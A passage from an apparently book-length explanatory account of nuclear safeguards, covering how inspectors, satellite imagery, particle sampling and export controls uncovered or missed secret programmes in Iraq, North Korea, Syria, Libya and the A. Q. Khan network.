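Lyman, who works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, lists several plants where the measured amount of nuclear material did not match the records. By 1994 a Japanese fuel factory at Tokai had 69 kg of plutonium unaccounted for. The operator attributed this to powder stuck in the equipment, and spent $100 million on cleaning and new equipment to bring the figure below 10 kg. At Sellafield in Britain, a pipe leaked liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium. The accountants noticed only after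 eight months, but still before the plant's safety staff did.

### An obsolete method of enrichment

Iraq had no such plant. Its declared material was mostly fuel for research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and fuel elements are fairly easy to count. Inspectors came twice a year. They inspected little more than a quarter of the site, according to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992). In other buildings there, Iraqi scientists were working on enrichment.

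Iraqi officials later said they had begun the secret programme because Israel bombed their Osirak reactor in 1981. Davis and Kay, both former inspectors in Iraq, report this explanation in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* but note that Iraq's original plans for the reactor remain unknown. From 1982 Iraqi scientists tried several ways of enriching uranium and put most of their effort into electromagnetic separation.

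This method uses calutrons, machines that fire a beam of electrically charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field. The lighter uranium-235 atoms curve more sharply than the uranium-238 atoms, so the two land in separate collectors. The United States made the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb this way, then abandoned the method because it was slow and used huge amounts of electricity. *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* reports that American analysts had discounted calutrons for the same reasons.

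In 1982, a report from the Los Alamos laboratory warned that calutrons might attract a country with plenty of money, labour and spare electricity, according to Albright and Hibbs (1991) in *Iraq's nuclear hide-and-seek*. The report listed 20 countries that had done research on calutrons, but Iraq was not one of them.

Iraq had cheap hydroelectric power, and much of the American research was public. Export controls did not cover the main parts. Iraq ordered the iron cores for its magnets from Europe in a rough form that would not arouse suspicion, and finished them at home. But it also bought controlled goods for centrifuges, including special steel, from a wide range of Western suppliers, which export controls failed to prevent.

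By 1990 Iraq was installing separators in a plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, and building a copy at Ash Sharqat. Davis and Kay estimate that the programme employed about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers and cost perhaps $5 billion to $10 billion. Iraq also broke the rules at a declared site, where it secretly made about 3 grams of plutonium in a safeguarded reactor. Inspectors missed this, though the amount was far too small for a bomb.

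### A defector, a convoy and specks of uranium

After Iraq's defeat in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to declare and give up its nuclear weapons programme, and gave inspectors the right to go anywhere. The first team arrived in May and soon located most of the declared reactor fuel, some of which Iraqi staff had buried in farmland during the bombing. The inspectors noticed that Tarmiya, which Iraq described as a transformer factory, had an electricity supply far too large for one.

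American officials already had a clue from Western hostages whom Iraq had held near nuclear sites and released in December 1990. One official told Albright and Hibbs that particles taken from the hostages pointed to calutrons, though analysts did not consider this conclusive. The following spring, an Iraqi electrical engineer defected and described a large calutron programme.

The inspectors' own samples gave stronger evidence. A calutron lets very little uranium-235 into the collector for uranium-238, so it leaves behind extremely depleted uranium. Laboratories found traces of it in the samples, and no other method could have produced it, according to the IAEA Bulletin's *Key Tools for Nuclear Inspections* (2002).

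Reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large metal discs, which were magnets from the calutrons, soon after the first team left. On 23 June a second team tried to inspect them at a military base, but guards kept the team out for three days, and by then the equipment had gone. On 28 June the inspectors arrived without warning at another base, at Fallujah. Guards again refused them entry, but some inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy of up to 100 trucks leaving by the back. Others drove around the base and photographed the magnets on the trucks while Iraqi security men fired shots.

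On 7 July Iraq admitted to its enrichment work and disclosed nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported, but it still denied wanting a bomb. In September inspectors acting on intelligence searched two buildings in Baghdad and found the programme's papers. Iraqi forces held the team in a car park for four days, but the inspectors managed to keep a progress report on the development of an implosion bomb.

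In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. *An Overview of the IAEA Action Team Activities in Iraq*, by Dillon and Baute, reports that Iraqi officials then led inspectors to a large store of documents on Kamel's chicken farm and claimed that he had hidden them from the government. The officials also confirmed the location of the main centrifuge laboratory, on the edge of Baghdad. Inspectors had only suspected where it was, despite four years with far greater rights than the IAEA normally has.

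### How close Iraq came to a bomb

Early estimates of how much highly enriched uranium Iraq had made were far too high. Press reports attributed a figure of 40 kg to the defector, who had no first-hand knowledge of it. A leaked American estimate was 12 kg, and UN inspectors thought Iraq had made 3 kg at most. Iraq declared that Tarmiya had produced about 600 grams of uranium enriched to an average of only 4%, too low for a bomb.

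Estimates of what would have happened without the war are less certain. Davis and Kay estimated that Iraq was 18 to 30 months away from having enough material for one bomb. They calculated that Tarmiya could eventually make 15 to 30 kg of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for one or two bombs. Dillon and Baute expected about 20 kg a year from both plants together. Only eight of the 70 large separators planned for Tarmiya were working when the bombing began, and Iraq had been installing about one a month. At that pace, installing the rest would have taken another five years. Another 17 were being assembled, so the pace was probably rising, but the 18-month estimate leaves little room for delays.

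Iraq also had a faster plan, which it admitted only in 1995. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it started a "crash programme" to make a bomb from its declared reactor fuel. Albright and Hibbs's figures imply that this fuel originally contained about 38 kg of uranium-235, more than one significant quantity, though the reactors had since used up some of it. By the IAEA's estimates, turning even spent fuel into bomb parts takes one to three months. Inspections were six months apart, so Iraq could in principle have finished before anyone noticed the fuel was missing.

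Iraq's reactor fuel was still intact in May 1991, and Iraq had not finished designing a weapon. According to FAS's *Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, how close Iraq came to a bomb is still open to debate. Dillon and Baute thought it prudent to assume that Iraq knew how to build one. If it did, its main obstacle was getting the material, and the accounting that tracked the reactor fuel mattered more than the failure to find Tarmiya might suggest.

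### Why inspectors had not looked further

States negotiated the rules for comprehensive safeguards in the early 1970s, when many expected nuclear power to become vital to their economies. According to *Nonproliferation, Safeguards, and Export Controls*, states without nuclear weapons worried that inspections would disrupt their industries or give the nuclear powers a commercial advantage. The rules therefore allowed the IAEA only the minimum information it needed and mostly limited its inspectors to a few "strategic points" in declared plants. Full safeguards did not begin until uranium was pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched, so inspectors did not routinely check mines and ore mills.

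The IAEA could also ask for a special inspection outside the declared sites, but it had never done so. Davis and Kay found no record of any government requesting one in Iraq. The agency's policy was not to work with intelligence services. This left the search for secret plants to governments, which had not expected calutrons.

### What the Additional Protocol changed

In 1993 the IAEA began a programme to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. This led to the Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that accepts the protocol has to report more of its nuclear activities, including uranium mines, and let inspectors visit and take environmental samples at places beyond its declared plants. At Tuwaitha, these rights would have let inspectors ask to see the rest of the site, where samples might have revealed the calutron work. Tarmiya would have been harder, because inspectors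 would first have needed a reason to go there.

The protocol is voluntary. Most states had accepted it by 2024, but it does not close the gap everywhere. Nuclear Engineering International reports that India, Israel and Pakistan, for example, accept safeguards only on particular items.

According to Lyman, the IAEA's head of safeguards conceded that the agency could not guarantee finding every secret site, even where the protocol applies. The agency has no spies or spy satellites, and Baker notes that it relies partly on voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies. Governments can withhold such information or get it wrong. In February 1992 inspectors in Iraq looked for an alleged underground reactor and found no evidence of one.

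Where the IAEA finds no sign of secret work, it may reduce some of its checks at declared plants. Kuperman and colleagues object that this relies too heavily on the agency's ability to find hidden plants. Their objection has some merit, because a secret enrichment plant could use material diverted from a declared site.

### Obstruction without a weapons programme

By the time inspections stopped in December 1998, the IAEA had mapped and dismantled Iraq's nuclear programme. Coe and Vaynman report in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that Iraq had suspended all its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Yet Iraq continued to obstruct inspectors, and then kept them out until November 2002.

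Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein feared inspections would help Washington overthrow him. The United States was supporting his opponents at the time, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams and reportedly used inspection visits to contact people plotting a coup. To be sure that Iraq had no weapons, inspectors would have had to search Saddam's palaces and question the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes and also protected Saddam. Either step could have revealed how to kill him.

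Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites of this kind. This alone proves little, because the palaces and the security office were also good places to hide weapons. Recordings of Saddam's meetings are better evidence, because in them he and senior officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

Official investigations after the war gave a different explanation: Saddam wanted Iran and his enemies at home to believe he might still have weapons. Coe and Vaynman reject this, but a ruler could both fear spies and benefit from his enemies' uncertainty. Fear of spies better explains why the worst disputes were about the palaces and his bodyguards.

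Other scholars, including Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, argue that no inspection could have proved that Iraq had no programme. Coe and Vaynman reply that enough inspectors, permanently stationed across the country, could have satisfied the US government. They point out that after the invasion the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team, searched the country thoroughly at modest cost. But Saddam had lost power by then, so the searchers no longer needed his consent.

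### The inspections of 2002 and 2003

Iraq let inspectors return in November 2002 under threat of invasion. By 7 March 2003 the IAEA had carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites. Its head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that its inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. American officials had said that Iraq was buying aluminium tubes for centrifuges, but the inspectors concluded that the tubes were probably for rockets. They also found that documents describing a uranium deal with Niger were forgeries.

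A separate UN team under Hans Blix looked for chemical and biological weapons and banned missiles. It found no stockpiles, but it discovered that Iraq's Al Samoud 2 missiles exceeded the permitted range. Iraq destroyed about 70 of them under supervision. Blix still had unanswered questions about old chemical and biological weapons, and said answering them would take months.

On 16 March US Vice-President Dick Cheney said on television that ElBaradei was wrong. The inspectors left two days later, and on 20 March the United States and its allies invaded without a new Security Council resolution. The Iraq Survey Group later found neither stockpiles nor an active nuclear programme.

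Coe and Vaynman report that American intelligence agencies had based their belief in continuing weapons programmes almost entirely on presumption. Iraq had hidden so much before 1991 that analysts did not expect to find direct evidence. Three months of inspections then uncovered no programme. How much this should have changed analysts' minds depended on how likely inspectors were to find a programme if one existed. Suppose an analyst was 80% sure that Iraq had one. If inspectors had a 60% chance of finding it, their failure should have lowered the analyst's confidence to about 62%. If they had only a 10% chance, it should have fallen only to about 78%. A low estimate of the inspectors' chances was understandable after the failures of the 1980s, but the inspectors of 2003 had much wider access and far better information about Iraq.

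Coe and Vaynman believe that full inspections would have prevented the war, and that Iraq would have accepted them if they had not threatened Saddam's security. This assumes that the United States mainly wanted Iraq to disarm. If it wanted to remove Saddam anyway, proof that he had no weapons might not have been enough.

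## North Korea in 1992 and Syria in 2007: satellite images and particle samples

The IAEA began checking North Korea while inspectors were still piecing together Iraq's programme. North Korea had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until April 1992. Inspectors looked for traces of past work inside the plants it had declared, and the United States let the agency use photographs from its spy satellites. The agency later used both methods in Syria, where Israel had already bombed the building that inspectors wanted to see.

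### What satellites can and cannot see

Satellites are most useful while a site is under construction. Until the roof goes on, a reactor's deep pit and thick shielding walls distinguish its foundations from those of a warehouse. Afterwards, an analyst may see little more than a large building with a power line. Analysts had only this kind of outside view of North Korea's enrichment hall at Yongbyon until American visitors saw inside it in 2010.

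A reactor also has to get rid of its heat. Removing 25 megawatts takes about 600 litres of river water a second if the water warms by 10°C, so a builder who wants to avoid a cooling tower needs a large pump house and a pipe back to the river. The heat shows up in infrared images only once the reactor is running.

Digging a tunnel leaves a heap of rock. A tunnel five metres high, five metres wide and a kilometre long produces 25,000 cubic metres, which swells to perhaps 37,000 once broken up. Piled three metres deep, it would cover more than a hectare. Analysts can estimate from the heap how much a state has dug, but they cannot tell what the tunnel is for.

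Some of the most telling changes in satellite images come after inspectors ask for a visit. On 2 May 2008 the IAEA asked to see three places suspected of links to the bombed Syrian building. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2008) reports that satellite images showed landscaping and the removal of large containers shortly after the request. The agency accepted that this work might have been unrelated to the reactor, but if it was related, the images recorded the removal of evidence.

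### What a wipe sample reveals

Inspectors take wipe samples with squares of very clean cotton. An inspector puts on fresh gloves, wipes a surface that collects dust and is seldom cleaned, such as the top of a duct, and seals the cloth in two bags. The IAEA keeps some cloths in reserve and sends others to laboratories in several countries under code numbers, so that the analysts do not know which state the samples came from.

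A laboratory can dissolve a whole cloth and measure the average enrichment of the uranium on it, but the average can hide a small amount of highly enriched uranium. If a cloth carries 99 specks of natural uranium and one equal speck of 90% enriched uranium, the average is 1.6%, which looks like harmless, slightly enriched material. Analysts therefore also shake the dust onto a disc and measure specks one at a time. A beam of ions knocks atoms off each speck, and a magnet sorts them by weight, as the magnets in Iraq's calutrons did to separate uranium.

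A speck of uranium oxide a thousandth of a millimetre across weighs about six trillionths of a gram, but it contains some 13 billion uranium atoms. If the uranium is natural, about 90 million of them are uranium-235. This is enough to measure the enrichment level.

| Measurement | What it indicates |
|---|---|
| Share of uranium-235 | How far someone has enriched the uranium |
| Uranium-236 | The uranium, or part of it, has been in a reactor |
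| Plutonium-240 compared with plutonium-239 | How long the fuel stayed in the reactor |
| Americium-241 compared with plutonium-241 | When someone last purified the plutonium |

The last measurement shows how long ago the plutonium was purified. Reprocessing removes the americium from plutonium, and new americium-241 then builds up as plutonium-241 decays with a half-life of 14.3 years. After t years there are 2^(t/14.3) − 1 americium atoms for each remaining atom of plutonium-241, ignoring the slow decay of americium. The ratio is about 5 per hundred after one year, 10 after two and 16 after three, so a laboratory can distinguish batches purified about a year apart.

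Natural uranium is much harder to date. Ten years after purification, a speck of the size above has produced only about 20 atoms of thorium-230, the decay product that analysts would count. Analysts can still examine the speck's shape and chemical form, which may show what stage of processing it came from.

### North Korea's one declared campaign

In May 1992 North Korea declared about 90 grams of separated plutonium. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), North Korea said it had reprocessed fuel from its Yongbyon reactor in a single campaign in 1990. Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste solutions that supposedly came from that campaign. In July 1992 the IAEA began to find that the results did not match the declaration.

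Separated plutonium and the traces left in the waste should have the same isotopic composition if they come from the same batch of fuel. North Korea's did not match, so it had probably separated other plutonium without declaring it. The americium clock also pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. But the IAEA could not tell from the samples whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. The amount mattered because a reactor of Yongbyon's size, 25 megawatts of heat, can make 6 to 7 kg of plutonium in a year at full power.

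Inspectors needed to measure the rest of the waste to find the quantity. Reprocessing a tonne of fuel leaves a predictable amount of radioactive waste, so the total would show roughly how much fuel North Korea had processed. American satellite photographs showed two undeclared structures at Yongbyon of the type that usually holds such waste. North Korea had disguised them with planted trees and other camouflage, according to a United Nations account. It refused the IAEA's request to visit them, saying they were military installations.

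On 9 February 1993 Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, formally demanded a special inspection, using a power the agency had left unused in Iraq. His staff showed the satellite images to the agency's Board of Governors, the 35 member states that oversee its work. A speaker in a training recording from PNNL, an American national laboratory, recalls that the Board had never seen such a presentation before. The images first showed the waste area, then the same ground covered with earth, grass and trees. A single photograph of the finished site would have shown only a grassy mound. The Board backed the demand on 25 February.

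North Korea refused again, and on 12 March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Board found the country in non-compliance on 1 April, as the IAEA records. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, but in March 1994 it stopped inspectors from completing their work at the reprocessing plant.

The last good evidence was in the reactor's fuel rods. Rods in place since the reactor started in 1986 would have absorbed more neutrons than rods loaded in 1989, when it had stood idle for more than two months. Inspectors could have measured rods from known positions to work out whether North Korea had removed a whole core that year. In May 1994 North Korea began to unload the fuel without letting inspectors select and set aside the rods they needed. Blix warned that the opportunity would be lost "within days", the Los Angeles Times (1994) reported. North Korea kept unloading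 the fuel and mixed up the rods.

The United States considered bombing Yongbyon. Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in June 1994, and in October the two governments agreed that North Korea would freeze its plutonium plants in return for two power reactors and deliveries of fuel oil. The deal put off inspection of the waste sites until the new reactors were well advanced, and it broke down in 2002 before inspectors had seen the sites. Sampling had caught a false declaration within months, but nobody could make North Korea explain it. The freeze stopped plutonium production at Yongbyon for eight years but left the question that had started the crisis unresolved.

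### An empty tunnel at Kumchang-ri

In 1998 American intelligence agencies concluded that North Korea might be breaking the freeze underground. Satellite images showed large-scale tunnelling at Kumchang-ri, about 40 km from Yongbyon, and some officials suspected a hidden reactor or reprocessing plant. After months of negotiation, North Korea agreed to a visit. The United States announced large shipments of food aid at about the same time, but denied paying for access.

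An American team visited the site in May 1999 and found a large set of empty tunnels. The State Department concluded that they contained neither a reactor nor a reprocessing plant, and that their size and layout were unsuitable for a reactor like the one at Yongbyon. The Americans returned in 2000 and found no change.

North Korea had had about nine months to remove equipment but could hardly have changed the shape of the caverns, so the visitors' measurements were stronger evidence than the absence of equipment. Neither could show what the tunnels were originally for. The satellite images had correctly shown digging, but inferring a reactor from a tunnel was a mistake that only people on the ground could correct.

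### A box beside the Euphrates

Around mid-2001, Syria began constructing a building in the desert near the Euphrates, at a site known as Dair Alzour or Al Kibar. Commercial satellites photographed it repeatedly over the next six years, and the images were available, but the IAEA had no particular reason to examine this building. Syria had added walls and roof sections to hide its shape, put much of it below ground, and used river water for cooling instead of a cooling tower.

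Photographs taken inside the Syrian building revealed a reactor vessel under construction, of the type at Yongbyon. According to later press accounts, Israeli agents copied the photographs from a Syrian nuclear official's computer in early 2007. American analysts matched features in the photographs to the building in satellite images. But American intelligence had only low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme, because it had found no plant to extract the plutonium.

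Israel bombed the building on 6 September 2007. Within seven weeks, Syria had taken away equipment and debris and had demolished and buried what was left. The IAEA was not told of the suspected reactor until April 2008, and its inspectors arrived almost ten months after the bombing, as the Arms Control Association notes. The agency complained about the late information and the use of force before it could investigate. With an earlier warning, inspectors might have seen the reactor intact, but Syria could also have refused them access, as North Korea had.

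Syria said that the building was a military site related to missiles, and that the pumps on the river supplied a civilian water treatment plant 5 km away. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) explains why the agency did not believe this. Before the bombing, the pumps fed the building and had no connection to the treatment plant. A return pipe ran from the building back to the river downstream. After the bombing, Syria removed parts of the return pipe and connected the pumps to the treatment plant. Images from just after the attack also showed a central hall, heavy shielding and a pond for spent fuel, which a missile workshop would not need.

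### Where the uranium came from

The wipe samples from June 2008 contained particles of chemically processed natural uranium, of a type not included in Syria's declared stock. Syria said the uranium must have come from the Israeli missiles. It also pointed out that one sample had only three uranium particles, while four others taken within 30 metres had none.

The second objection had some force, since so few particles in one place are weak evidence and could be contamination. But the IAEA found a significant number of particles across all the samples. The missile explanation was weaker. Armour-piercing weapons normally use depleted uranium, which has less uranium-235 than natural uranium, and the agency thought the shape and spread of the particles made munitions an unlikely source.

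At a small, declared research reactor near Damascus, inspectors found uranium particles that did not match Syria's declared stock. Syria's first two explanations failed when the IAEA tested them. Syria then admitted that its scientists had made tens of grams of a uranium compound from yellowcake produced at Homs. Inspectors took samples at Homs in April 2011, and the results fitted the new account. The IAEA returned the matter to routine inspection. Samples can support an explanation as well as refute one, provided that inspectors can reach the place it refers to.

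Syria refused to give IAEA inspectors a second visit to the bombed site or access to the debris. In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. The wording reflects a long-standing view within the agency that it cannot get absolute proof of compliance or violation and has to draw reasonable inferences. In June the IAEA Board found Syria in non-compliance by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions, and referred the case to the Security Council, which took no action.

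### Behind the walls

Syria let inspectors take samples at the three related places in 2024, the last year of Bashar al-Assad's rule. The Arms Control Association (2025) reports that samples from one of them contained many particles of processed natural uranium, some consistent with turning yellowcake into uranium oxide, an early step in making fuel. The particles were still detectable 16 years after the agency first asked to go there, despite the landscaping.

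Assad fell that December, and the new government promised unrestricted access. On 17 July 2026 it told the IAEA about an undeclared store of nuclear material. American officials had said the material was yellowcake, according to *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* (Davenport, 2026). Inspectors instead found about 73 tonnes of uranium metal. In *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*, Stephanie Liechtenstein of the Associated Press (2026) quotes the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, as saying that they had to "tear down walls" and squeeze through narrow passages to reach it.

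About 55 of the 73 tonnes of uranium metal were in finished fuel rods, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Board Wraps up Probe into Syria’s Past Secret Nuclear* (2026). The Yongbyon reactor holds about 50 tonnes, so this was roughly one full load. Uranium metal is so dense that all 73 tonnes, without their cladding and boxes, would take up less than four cubic metres, too little for any satellite to find by size. However, Axios' *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026) reports that Israel and the United States had been watching a suspected store called "Site 99" for two years.

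At the reactor site, Syrian workers dug up the cooling system, and inspectors confirmed on 29 August that it was consistent with a reactor's. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026) reports that the IAEA also concluded Syria had planned reprocessing at one of the three related places. This partly fills the gap that had troubled American analysts in 2007, though it is evidence only of a plan, not of a working plant. Grossi said the reactor's design was very efficient for making weapons material, but added that "intentions cannot be judged".

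On 9 September 2026 the Board closed the case unanimously. The agency's 2011 judgement had been right, but the physical proof came only after a change of government. Syria still has no Additional Protocol, and the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (c)* (2026) urges it to conclude one without delay.

### Using cheap methods to aim costly ones

In North Korea, the samples showed that the declaration was false but not where to look next, while the photographs showed two structures that somebody had tried to hide but that could have been military. The mismatch in the samples made it reasonable to demand entry to those two sites and no others.

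Each piece of the Syrian evidence was weaker. In 2008, with satellite images, a site visit and the first samples, the IAEA still could not exclude a non-nuclear purpose. A few particles of natural uranium suggest that someone worked with uranium, but not that there was a reactor. The photographs from inside were the most specific evidence, but a government can fake a photograph or take it at another site, and after the claims about Iraq in 2003 few would have accepted them on trust. They became convincing once analysts could match them to a particular building and its pipes.

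Inspectors can also save work by using methods in the right order. Suppose a country has 1,000 large buildings and one of them is a secret plant. Reviewing satellite images costs little per building. Suppose this review detects a real plant 90% of the time and wrongly flags 2% of the other buildings. Visiting a building to take wipe samples costs far more. Suppose a visit also detects a real plant 90% of the time, but wrongly flags only 1% of innocent sites.

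| | Visits | Chance of finding the plant | Expected false accusations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images only | 0 | 90% | 20 |
| Samples everywhere | 1,000 | 90% | 10 |
| Images first, then samples at flagged sites | about 21 | 81% | 0.2 |

The combination detects somewhat less but avoids nearly all the visits and false accusations. Kumchang-ri would be one of the 20 innocent sites in this scheme. The visit there served its purpose, but arranging it took months of bargaining, so a suspicious government may not allow even 21 visits.

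The weakness of this approach is that inspectors never visit a plant the images miss. The images missed Al Kibar for most of its six years. Adding 20 random visits would help little, because they would have only about a 2% chance of including the right building among the 979 or so left. A second cheap method that fails for different reasons, such as tracking purchases, would help more. While it was building the reactor, Syria tried to buy pumping equipment, large quantities of graphite, and barite, a mineral that makes concrete better at stopping radiation. Syria said the barite was for hospital treatment rooms, but the shipping papers listed its use as acid filtration, and Syria's atomic energy agency stopped the deliveries after the bombing. Putting a roof over the reactor does not hide these orders, because they leave records with suppliers in other countries.

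## The Khan network and Libya: tracking centrifuge parts

Supplier records matter most when a plant is too small to find from the air, as centrifuge plants usually are. From the mid-1970s until 2003, the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan bought centrifuge equipment around the world, first for his own country and later to sell to other countries. Western governments knew about some of the purchases early but took decades to stop him.

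### Small halls and low electricity bills

A gas centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas in a cylinder. The molecules containing uranium-238 are heavier, so they concentrate slightly near the wall and leave the gas nearer the middle with a little more uranium-235. The machine then draws off one enriched stream and one depleted stream.

A single centrifuge enriches very little uranium because it holds only a few grams of gas at a time, as Wood, Glaser and Kemp explain in *Physics Today* (2008). Operators link centrifuges in series to raise the enrichment and in parallel to raise the output. In *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks*, Albright and Hinderstein estimate that 500 centrifuges of the first type Pakistan used could make about a quarter of a bomb's worth of uranium a year. At that rate, making enough uranium for one bomb a year would take about 2,000 centrifuges.

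Even 2,000 centrifuges fit in a modest building. The American gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge covered 44 acres (18 hectares) and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a centrifuge plant that could make enough material for one bomb a year would have fitted in a school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes both descriptions from R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because Oak Ridge was designed for a far larger output. Power per square metre of floor is a fairer comparison, and *Physics Today* gives about 10,000 watts for diffusion and 160 for centrifuges.

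A centrifuge hall uses 160 watts of power per square metre, about as much as a catering business, so infrared cameras cannot pick it out. Most of its pipes run below atmospheric pressure, so very little gas escapes, and nobody can detect the traces more than a few kilometres away.

### Lists, licences and end users

Governments tried early on to control the centrifuges themselves. In 1954 the United States stopped a German firm from selling centrifuges to Brazil (Burr 2015), and in the 1960s it pressed the Netherlands and other allies to keep the technology secret.

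Today's export controls developed after India's nuclear test in 1974, when exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its members agree on lists of goods to control and write them into their own laws. Some listed items, such as complete enrichment plants and parts designed for them, have only nuclear uses. Others, such as strong alloys and precise machine tools, are called dual-use goods because ordinary factories also buy them.

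A firm that wants to export a listed item has to apply for a licence and say who will use it and what for. The buyer usually signs an end-user certificate. Officials can compare the order with what they know about the buyer, and sometimes visit later to see whether the goods are where they should be. When a government refuses a licence, it tells the other members, so that the buyer cannot simply go to a firm in another member country. The controls also cover know-how. Global Affairs Canada, for example, applies them to technology for listed nuclear items but exempts information already in the public domain.

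Tracking works best for materials and components that few firms make, because there are few sellers to watch. It also helps that a programme has to buy so many things. Suppose it places 200 orders for scarce goods, and each has a 1% chance of making someone suspicious enough to report it. The chance of at least one report is 87%. If the state can make most of these goods at home and places only 20 orders, the chance falls to 18%.

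### What Khan took from the Netherlands

Khan worked from 1972 to 1975 for FDO, a Dutch contractor to Urenco, the enrichment consortium of Britain, Germany and the Netherlands. *Part 1* (2021), a summary of a British government file on the affair, suggests that he gained access to secret papers largely through a misunderstanding, as his clearance covered only "restricted" ones. He spent 16 days translating details of a German centrifuge. His employers let him take documents home, and staff saw him in the production area with a writing pad. It later emerged that he had asked colleagues to photograph drawings.

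The file contains no sign that Khan took the job to steal anything. Wood, Glaser and Kemp think India's 1974 nuclear test prompted him to start copying designs. In 1975 he was removed from centrifuge work because of security concerns, and he returned to Pakistan.

Ruud Lubbers, then the Dutch economy minister and later prime minister, said he heard in 1975 that Khan was stealing secrets. Dawn's *Dutch let Khan go at CIA's request* reports that Lubbers told Dutch radio the CIA had asked the Netherlands to let Khan go and follow him. According to the British file, it became known only in 1979 how serious the leak was. Lubbers was speaking long afterwards, so the file is probably the better guide to what London knew, but it doesn't establish what the CIA knew.

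Khan also brought home the names of suppliers. According to Mian (2007), in *A review of Nuclear Black Markets*, the Washington Post reported in 1979 that he had left with "lists of subcontractors and probably blueprints for the plant". Pakistan ordered 6,200 steel tubes, and Khan visited the factory that made them. Within about four years of his return, a newspaper had published his name, his employer and his method of buying.

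### From buyer to seller

In the 1980s Khan began using his suppliers to serve other countries. The table combines Albright and Hinderstein's findings with two later accounts, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) for Libya and RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux?* (2023).

| Country | Dealings with the network | What it received |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | From 1987 | Drawings, sample parts and, in the mid-1990s, about 500 centrifuges |
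| Iraq | Offer in 1990 | Nothing, by its own account; officials suspected a trap |
| North Korea | 1990s to about 2000 | About two dozen centrifuges and some measuring equipment |
| Libya | First offer in 1984, main deliveries from 1997 | Centrifuges, parts, uranium hexafluoride and a weapon design |

Libya turned Khan down in 1984 because an official thought the project was too demanding for the country. It later went back to him, got a single centrifuge working by October 2000, and then ordered 5,000 of a more advanced type, soon raising the order to 10,000. Each of these centrifuges has about 100 different components, so the order came to about a million parts.

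Ordering a million centrifuge parts from one firm would have attracted attention. The network therefore spread the work over workshops in Malaysia, Turkey, South Africa and elsewhere, choosing countries with weak export laws, according to the Wilson Center's *The Black Market in Nuclear Technology*. The workshops imported metal or smaller components, made their parts and sent them to Dubai under false end-user certificates. The network repacked the parts there and shipped them to Libya. The IAEA lists 13 countries where firms or individuals in this supply chain were based.

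Export controls were poorly suited to detecting the network's purchases. A licensing officer in Europe might see only an order for metal from a Malaysian engineering company. That company's factory supplied about 15% of the components meant for Libya, but its owners also seem not to have known what the parts were for. Because the same false story covered many orders, the chance that at least one would be reported was lower than the number of orders would suggest.

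### Five containers at Taranto

On 4 October 2003 the BBC China, a German-owned ship bound from Dubai to Tripoli, made an unscheduled stop at Taranto in southern Italy. American and Italian officials gave the captain the numbers of five containers to unload. The containers held thousands of centrifuge parts from the Malaysian factory.

The officials knew which containers to ask for because Western intelligence services had informers inside the network. The seized shipment was the fourth from that factory. The officials missed another consignment, which reached Libya in March 2004, Business Recorder reported. But the seizure led investigators to other suppliers. A raid in South Africa uncovered a system of pipes and equipment built to run 1,000 centrifuges, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*.

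Libya announced on 19 December 2003 that it would give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes. American officials disagreed about how much the seizure of the centrifuge parts had influenced the decision. One told reporters that it seemed to have sped up secret talks between Libya, the United States and Britain, while another thought it hard to reach a definite conclusion (Dawn's *Seizure of N-parts led to Libya's decision*). Spencer Abraham, the US energy secretary, also pointed to the recent fall of Saddam Hussein. Since the talks were already under way, the parts were probably more useful as evidence that Libya could not deny than as a reason for it to abandon its nuclear programme.

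On 27 January 2004 an American and British team flew 55,000 pounds (25 tonnes) of uranium hexafluoride, centrifuge equipment and other material out of Libya, along with the weapon designs. Abraham (2004) said in *Remarks By United States Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham* that this was less than 5% by weight of what was to leave the country. Arab News (2004) reported that a ship sailed in March with 500 tons more, which the White House described as the last of the known nuclear weapons equipment.

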